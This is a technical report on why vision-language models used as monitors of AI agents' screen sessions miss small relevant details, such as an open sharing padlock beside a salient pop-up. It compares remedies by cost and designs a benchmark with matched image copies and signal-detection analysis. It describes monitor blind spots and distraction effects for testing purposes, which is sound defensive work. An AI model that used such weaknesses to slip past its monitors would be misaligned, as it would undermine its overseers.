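| Interface text, 100 kB | 25,000 | $20,000 | As above, but longer | 20 |

A crop is cheap if the operator knows where to look, for example because the sharing icons are always in one column. If the monitor has to choose the area itself, it needs another call and may choose badly. Enlarging the whole screen avoids that choice but costs eight times as much. It can also raise more false alarms if the monitor judges each quarter separately, since four independent checks with a 2% false alarm rate would flag 7.8% of harmless sessions. A crop also doesn't help when the model can read a detail but doesn't understand it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* discarded questions that a sharp crop would make obvious, and on the remaining questions, image-manipulation tools gave models only modest gains.

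False alarms from the second pass could cost more than its computing. The critic that Shin tested raised a false alarm in three of 24 harmless written cases. At that rate, 9,900 harmless sessions would produce about 1,240 false alarms, which would cost almost $6,200 to review. The pass would then have to catch ten of the 19 missed violations to pay for itself. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three false alarms.

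Hou and colleagues found that a second opinion can lower accuracy. A stronger model criticised Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers to a set of questions, mostly about driving scenes, and Haiku then answered again. It corrected 49% of its wrong answers but changed 32% of its right answers to wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell from 62.7% to 60.8%. The net effect would be worse for a monitor, because 99% of the sessions in the example are harmless and criticism could turn a correct verdict on any of them into a wrong one.

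The cost of interface text depends on its length. Anthropic estimates 2,500 tokens for an average web page of 10 kB and 25,000 for a long page of 100 kB. An accessibility tree may be smaller or larger than the page it describes. At 25,000 tokens, the text would cost more than it could save in the example, even if it recovered all 19 misses. Sending only the elements that changed since the last screenshot would cost less, but could leave out a file that was already public. Adding text could either raise or lower the number of false alarms, because it can show whether a padlock is open but can also include alarming words from irrelevant parts of the page.

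Anthropic halves these prices for requests that can wait, which suits a model judging finished sessions but not a monitor that has to stop an agent. On Opus 5.5, storing input adds 25% to its normal price, but reading it back costs 5% of that price, so a second pass over the same image can cost less than the table shows. On Haiku 5.5, every computing cost in the table falls to one-fortieth, so review time would be the main expense, and a single extra catch would pay for any of the remedies.

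An operator could also use the expensive remedies only on the screenshots most likely to need them. Hou and colleagues trained a small model to predict, from the image and question alone, whether a larger VLM would answer wrongly. Its AUROC was about 0.8. At the reported settings, it identified 52% to 76% of the errors, and 25% to 43% of its warnings were right. If a similar predictor worked on screenshots, checking the enlarged quarters of only the riskiest fifth would cost about $1,700 instead of $8,611, plus the small cost of running the predictor. Some missed details would remain in the screenshots that weren't checked.

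The same researchers trained a small model to write a short hint for each question, pointing to the relevant part of the image. On the kinds of questions used in training, the hints raised Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy from 78.3% to 84.3%, and the cost per thousand questions from $0.90 to $0.95. When the hint came from a different image, the gain disappeared. All the tests used multiple-choice questions, which indicate what to look for, whereas a monitor's hint model would have to pick out the sharing icon without a question about it.

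## Building a benchmark that separates salience from relevance

Ordinary accuracy can't show whether a monitor follows salience or relevance, because large things in natural images are often the relevant ones. Suppose a test has 100 images, and in 85 of them the relevant item is also the most salient. A model that always reports the most salient item scores 85%. A model that looks for the relevant item but misreads 15 images for unrelated reasons also scores 85%. Telling the two models apart requires a separate score for the 15 images in which the most salient item isn't the relevant one.

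### Does the answer depend on the image?

A tester first has to know whether the model uses the relevant part of the image at all. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* measured this for six open VLMs. Software located the region that each question was about and blurred it. The study then compared the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens before and after the blur:

sensitivity = Σₜ *p*(*t*) ln[*p*(*t*) / *p′*(*t*)]

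Here *p*(*t*) is the probability of token *t* with the original image and *p′*(*t*) is its probability with the blurred one. The result is zero if the probabilities are unchanged. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no" and the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 78%, the result is about 0.05, which the study used as its cut-off for a nearly unchanged output.

Across three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of samples fell below the cut-off, depending on the model and benchmark. In a check on one model, about 42% of outputs stayed nearly the same when the relevant region was blurred, compared with only 6% when the whole image was blurred. This suggests that the model used the images, but often not the part the question was about.

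A blurred spoon may still look like a spoon, in which case the model's answer should stay the same. These figures, which reach 97%, therefore don't measure how often models ignored the evidence. The highest figures mostly come from a benchmark with many charts and diagrams, for which blurring one region is a poor test.

The study also looked at 83 samples with nearly unchanged outputs. Using each model's encoder, a simple classifier could tell with 72% to 79% accuracy whether the image was blurred, yet the models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of the samples. The 2% is for Qwen3-VL, and the study chose the samples based on that model's insensitivity, so the 6% to 11% for the other five models is better evidence. The classifier's accuracy also doesn't show that the encoders captured what was in the blurred region.

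In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred whole images in seven steps, until no outlines were recognisable. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects a photograph contains, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct. Random guesses would match the original answer at all seven steps only 1 time in 128. Zhou and colleagues caution that an unchanged answer can still be justified if the blurred image contains enough evidence.

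A better check edits the image so that the correct answer changes. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, replaced the object named in the question with an unrelated one, and six models still said that the original object was there 27% to 63% of the time. A benchmark for monitors therefore needs a copy of each scene without the target, and it should give credit only when the monitor gets both versions right. A monitor that always raises an alarm would then score zero, even though it would be right on half of the images.

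### Five copies of one scene

The copies should differ only in what the tester is studying. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) tested 22 models that, like CLIP, match images to captions. In earlier tests of this kind, the two images in a pair differed in 97% of their pixels on average, so a model could often tell them apart without noticing the detail being tested. Delisle and Perona made pairs that differ in one detail and about 8% of their pixels. All 22 models had done well on the earlier tests but scored at or below chance on the new pairs.

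For the screenshot of the file-storage program, the design needs at least five copies. The alarm rates in the table are invented.

| Copy | Sharing icon | Pop-up | Correct response | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small target alone | Open padlock, 24 pixels | No | Alarm | 75% |
| Small target with distractor | Open padlock, 24 pixels | Yes | Alarm | 65% |
| Large target | Open padlock in a panel as big as the pop-up | No | Alarm | 95% |
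| Distractor alone | Closed padlock | Yes | No alarm | 8% |
| Neither | Closed padlock | No | No alarm | 2% |

The copies without a target show a closed padlock instead of a blank space, so the monitor can't succeed just by detecting an icon. The pop-up must not cover the icon or the file name. An alarm should count as a hit only if the monitor names the exposed file, because otherwise the monitor might get credit for an alarm about the pop-up.

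Making the target small lowers the hit rate by 20 percentage points, from 95% to 75%. Adding the pop-up lowers it by another 10 points, to 65%, and raises the false alarm rate by 6 points, from 2% to 8%. The pop-up therefore makes the monitor worse at telling an exposed file from a private one. If it had only made the monitor readier to raise an alarm, the hit rate would have risen along with the false alarm rate.

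A sixth copy, with the large target beside the pop-up, would show whether the pop-up also interferes with targets that are easy to see.

### What the patterns mean

The tester then repeats the test with an enlarged crop, to control for legibility, and with an open question, to control for reportability. The crops should come from the copies without the pop-up and include both open and closed padlocks. For each crop, the tester asks directly whether the padlock is open. All columns below use the operator's actual instruction except those for the crop and the open question.

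| Small target alone | Small target with distractor | Enlarged crop | Open question | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Missed | Recognised | Missed | Poor resolution |
| Reported | Missed | Recognised | Either | Salience competition |
| Missed | Missed | Recognised | Reported | Narrow instruction |
| Missed | Missed | Not recognised | Missed | Unfamiliar icon, or an answer based on what is usual |

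The first row has a weakness, since a model that can read the padlock icon may still omit it from an open description as unimportant. Asking the model directly about the padlock in the full screenshot would settle this, because a correct answer would show that the image was sharp enough.

A tester can conclude little from a single scene because the monitor's answers vary from run to run. A tester with, say, 154 scenes could compare the monitor's responses to the small target with and without the pop-up.

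| | Reported with pop-up | Missed with pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported alone** | 93 | 23 |
| **Missed alone** | 8 | 30 |

In 23 scenes, the results fit salience competition. But in 8 others, the monitor found the icon only when the pop-up was there, which distraction can't explain. If random variation produces both patterns equally often, it also explains about 8 of the 23, and the pop-up probably caused the misses in the other 15 or so, which make up 10% of all scenes.

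Even those 15 misses could come from the pop-up's wording rather than its appearance. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) kept a target object fixed and varied the objects added around it. Larger distractors lowered accuracy more, but objects associated with a different answer did the most harm, while those associated with the right answer did little or none. A tester should therefore also run the test with a plain grey box the size of the pop-up, and with a small box containing the pop-up's text. If the grey box causes as many misses as the pop-up, the wording isn't needed to explain them.

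### Changing the rule and keeping the pixels

Removing a pop-up changes thousands of pixels, and some of those changes may affect the model's answer in unintended ways. The tester can avoid this by keeping the image the same and changing the rule. If the rule is "report files that are open to the public", the icon is the target and the pop-up is the distractor. Changing the rule to "report advertisements" reverses this.

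| Response to the file rule | Response to the advertisement rule | What the monitor follows |
|---|---|---|
| File | Pop-up | The rule |
| Pop-up | Pop-up | Salience, or a general interest in pop-ups |
| File | File | A general interest in exposed files |
| Pop-up | File | Neither rule nor salience |

The second row is ambiguous because the pop-up is both large and an advertisement. Half of the scenes should therefore reverse the sizes, with a small advertising badge and a large panel about file sharing. When the task is to look for advertisements, a monitor biased toward salience will then wrongly report the sharing panel, while one biased toward pop-ups or advertisements in general won't.

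The benchmark should count how often the monitor reports the wrong item. Suppose it reports the large item in 12% of cases when the rule names the small one, and the small item in 2% of cases when the rule names the large one. This 10-point difference measures salience bias more directly than a low hit rate for small items does, because small items can be hard to read even when nothing competes with them.

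Delisle and Perona also use "swap" edits, which exchange a property between two objects. In a file list, the open padlock on the customer records could trade places with the closed one on a public price list. Both copies would then contain one open padlock and one closed one, so the monitor would have to work out which file each belongs to.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A monitor may report more large items than small ones because it can identify them better, or because it needs less evidence to report them. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the basic model, in which an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence for it passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence when a signal is present and when it is absent, measured in units of the evidence's spread. The criterion,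 *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the hit rate, another name for recall, and *F* is the share of target-free cases that produce a false alarm. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive *c* means the observer is reluctant to report, and a negative *c* means it reports readily.

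| Items | Hits | False alarms | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 84% | 31% | 0.99 | −0.50 | 1.49 | −0.25 |
| Small | 50% | 7% | 0.00 | −1.48 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

This monitor's sensitivity is almost the same for small and large items. Its hit rate is much lower for small items mainly because it requires more evidence before reporting them. If it applied the same criterion to small items as to large ones, it would report 84% of the small targets and raise false alarms on 31% of the harmless small items. Its operator should lower the threshold for small items before paying for sharper images.

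If the false-alarm rate for small items were 31% instead of 7%, *d′* would be only 0.50. The monitor would then be poor at telling small targets from harmless items, and lowering its threshold would mostly add false alarms.

The calculation requires a false-alarm rate for each size, so the tester has to include harmless items that match the targets, such as small closed padlocks and large panels about private files. If the tester used one set of empty screens for both sizes, the false-alarm rates would be the same, and every difference in hits would look like a difference in sensitivity.

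The formulas fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which used *d′* to test whether VLMs could recognise individual animals, replaced each rate with (*x* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1), where *x* is the number of "yes" answers and *n* the number of trials. With no false alarms in 50 trials, the corrected rate is about 1%. With none in 500, it is about 0.1%. The extra trials alone add about 0.76 to *d′*, so results for different sizes should come from equal numbers of trials.

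A monitor's criterion also depends on its prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged texts under instructions designed to make them more or less willing to give a particular answer. In the 14 comparisons where no model was stuck near 0% or 100%, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while *d′* shifted reliably only three times. A test report should include the full prompt, because an operator who rewrites it may get a different balance of misses and false alarms from the same model.

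The simple formulas assume that the evidence varies by the same amount whether a target is present or absent. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that this assumption was wrong for three language models answering factual questions. The slope of *z*(*H*) plotted against *z*(*F*), which would be 1 if the assumption held, was 0.52 to 0.63 for the instruction-trained models.

With a slope of 0.6, relaxing the criterion for small items until false alarms reached 31% would raise hits from 50% to only about 72%. The monitor would therefore be better at identifying large items, despite the equal *d′* values. The tester can check this by asking for a suspicion rating from 0 to 9 instead of a yes or no, and calculating the hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds.

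### How many scenes

Testing the same scene with and without the pop-up takes fewer scenes than testing separate sets, because scenes that the monitor always gets right or always gets wrong cancel out. Only the pairs in which the two answers disagree carry information. If *ψ* is the share of pairs that disagree and *δ* is the difference to detect, the number of pairs required is

*n* = (1.96 √*ψ* + 0.84 √(*ψ* − *δ*²))² / *δ*²

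The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a 10-point difference when 20% of pairs disagree,

*n* = (1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.436)² / 0.01 ≈ 154

In the earlier example with 154 scenes, 31 pairs disagreed, and they split 23 to 8. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time. With separate sets of scenes instead of pairs, detecting a fall from 75% to 65% would take about 330 scenes per set, or 660 in total.

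Detecting a smaller effect takes far more pairs, about 625 for a 5-point difference with the same rate of disagreement. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 506 questions with and without an irrelevant addition to the image. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 12.8 points. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, a difference that would take about 600 pairs to detect even if only 10% of them disagreed, or about 1,200 if 20% did. With 506 pairs, the larger falls are clear enough, but the smaller ones could easily be noise.

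Several pairs from one scene aren't independent evidence. Suppose the tester makes five pairs from each scene, with the icon beside a different file each time, and results from the same scene have a correlation of 0.3. The required number of pairs then rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, to about 339. These would come from 68 scenes, so the tester would need fewer scenes but more images than with one pair per scene.

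### Making the screenshots

Web pages are the easiest material to use because the tester can edit the code and take a new screenshot. The rest of the page can stay the same, since no image generator has to fill in a gap. Nguyen et al. and Ma et al. both made test images this way.

To build the file-storage example, the tester saves the page, switches one padlock between open and closed, and turns the pop-up on or off. Freezing the clock and disabling animations prevents accidental differences. A pixel-by-pixel comparison should confirm that nothing outside those two areas has changed. The tester should send the screenshots at the size the monitor receives in practice, and take the crop from the original screenshot.

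Each scene needs ten images, with the padlock at four sizes, each with and without the pop-up, plus two copies with no target. The 154 scenes therefore need 1,540 screenshots. At the earlier estimate of 1.48 cents per screenshot, asking Claude Opus 5.5 one question about each costs about $23. Checking the scenes by hand will probably cost more than running the model.

### Making the video clips

Video is harder to edit because the tester has to remove an object and its shadow from every frame. With a fixed camera, the tester can instead film the parts separately and combine them. In the earlier station hall example, actors could stage the bag theft on the left, then the dancers could perform in the middle with nobody near the bag. If nobody crosses the line between the two areas and the light stays the same, software can join the left part of one recording to the rest of the other.

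The clip without a theft should include a similar but harmless action, such as the bag's owner picking it up. Otherwise the monitor could succeed by reporting any movement near the bag. To make the target larger, the actors can repeat the theft closer to the camera, though that also changes the angle and the amount of detail.

The tester should control timing separately by using the same frame times for all copies and checking that the frames sent to the model show the theft. An enlarged crop should use those frames too. If it is taken from the full recording at a higher frame rate, any improvement could be due to the extra frames as well as the larger picture. The tester should also report how many frames show the theft, because one that looks small on screen but is visible for five seconds may be easier to detect than one that looks large but is visible for half a second.

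### Traces of editing

Photographs and ordinary video usually need some editing, and models may react to the edit itself. Bae and colleagues found that pasting objects into a photograph could lead a model to remark that the image "might be a composite or edited photo". They switched to an image generator for photographs and had people check the results.

Covering an object can also leave evidence of it in the image. When Lan and colleagues blacked out only the object's pixels, Qwen3-VL-8B still reported the object 94% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 99% for the original images. Blacking out the whole rectangle around the object lowered the rate to 84%. Masking only the object's pixels leaves its outline, from which a model can often infer what the object was.

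Generators also make mistakes. Delisle and Perona checked their edited images by hand and discarded 22% of them, including 41% of those meant to add or remove an object. The five-copy design relies on adding and removing objects. If a photograph needs two such edits and each fails independently 41% of the time, only 35% of scenes will be usable, so a tester who wants 154 scenes would have to start with about 445 or retry the failed edits.

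Discarding bad images still leaves subtler traces of editing in the rest. One remedy is to run every copy of a scene through the generator, including the copy that needs no change. For that copy, the generator adds something irrelevant and then removes it. If the monitor's answers differ between the untouched scene and this sham edit, the editing itself affects the answers.

### Agreeing on what is relevant

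People also have to agree on what the monitor should report. Wen and colleagues found that groups of people sometimes disagree about which object in a scene matters most. Agreement should be higher with a written rule, but the tester has to measure it. To do this, at least five people could read the rule, examine the image with no time limit and the ability to zoom, and mark what they would report.

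Requiring all five people to agree excludes many scenes. If each person independently marks the intended target 90% of the time, all five will do so in only 59% of scenes, while at least four will in 92%. Scenes with less agreement are still useful, but they belong in a separate group because a "miss" there may reflect a reasonable reading of the rule.

People should check the distractor too. Sun and colleagues had people confirm that each addition was clearly meaningful, factually correct and irrelevant to the question, so that the right answer stayed the same. They designed some additions to suggest a plausible wrong answer, so the test measures susceptibility to misleading content more than to visual prominence. For a test of salience, people should also compare how strongly the target and the distractor stand out without a rule to follow.

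### Graders with the same bias

If a VLM grades the answers, its own salience bias can distort the results, as with the automatic listener that seemed to favour prominent objects. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLMs as graders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers inserted errors, such as a wrong colour or an omitted detail, into good answers about images and checked whether the score fell.

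When the graders scored one answer at a time, they did not lower the score for 25% to 48% of the errors, depending on the grader and its instructions. They failed to prefer the good answer in 12% to 23% of cases when they saw it side by side with the faulty one. But side-by-side comparison also made them too strict, and they preferred the original more than three-quarters of the time even when people considered the change harmless.

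A monitor's report is easier to mark if it has a fixed form. The tester can require the name of the exposed file, or "none", and use ordinary software to compare it with the correct answer. Where free text is unavoidable, a grader that receives the written answer key but not the image can't be distracted by the pop-up. People should then mark a sample from each size of target to check the grader. If the monitor reports 50% of small targets and the grader wrongly gives credit for a fifth of the misses, the measured rate will be 60%, and the benchmark will understate how often the monitor misses small targets.

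### Reporting results by size

For screens, it makes more sense to group targets by their width in pixels after any resizing than by their share of the image. The groups could be, for example, under 12, 12 to 24, 24 to 48, and over 48 pixels. Zhang and colleagues put everything below 0.5% of the image in their smallest group, which held 773 questions. On a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that group would include both a 24-pixel icon and a button 100 pixels wide.

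Each group needs enough scenes to be tested separately. Running four tests also makes a false positive more likely. Dividing the 5% significance level by four corrects for this but raises the number of pairs needed per group from 154 to about 220. The same 220 scenes can be used for all four groups if the tester renders the target at each size.

### Controls in existing tests

The table shows which of these controls the main comparisons in existing tests include.

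| Test | Copy without target | Same target with and without distractor | Enlarged crop | Open question | Rule changes, pixels fixed | Results by target size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, object removal | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dahou and colleagues, odd one out | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Zhang and colleagues, cropping | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
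| Shin, unrequested hazards | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues, web patterns | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Ma and colleagues, distracted agents | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sun and colleagues, misleading additions | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bae and colleagues, added objects | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Delisle and Perona, single edits | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
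| Song and Lee, anomaly definitions | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Wen and colleagues have a partial entry because they removed objects one at a time, so a scene could lose its distractor or its target but never both. Shin's entry is partial because, although the instruction changed while the image stayed fixed, the star was never the target of one rule and the distractor of another. The entries for Dahou and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues are partial because both studies grouped results by how much the odd item differed from its neighbours, not by how much of the image it covered.

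No test in the table combines an enlarged crop with a distractor that the researchers add or remove, so none distinguishes poor resolution from salience competition in the same scene. The tests by Sun and colleagues and by Bae and colleagues would be the easiest to extend because they already have matched images with and without distractors. They would need a crop of the relevant area, a copy of the image in which the correct answer changes, and targets of several sizes.
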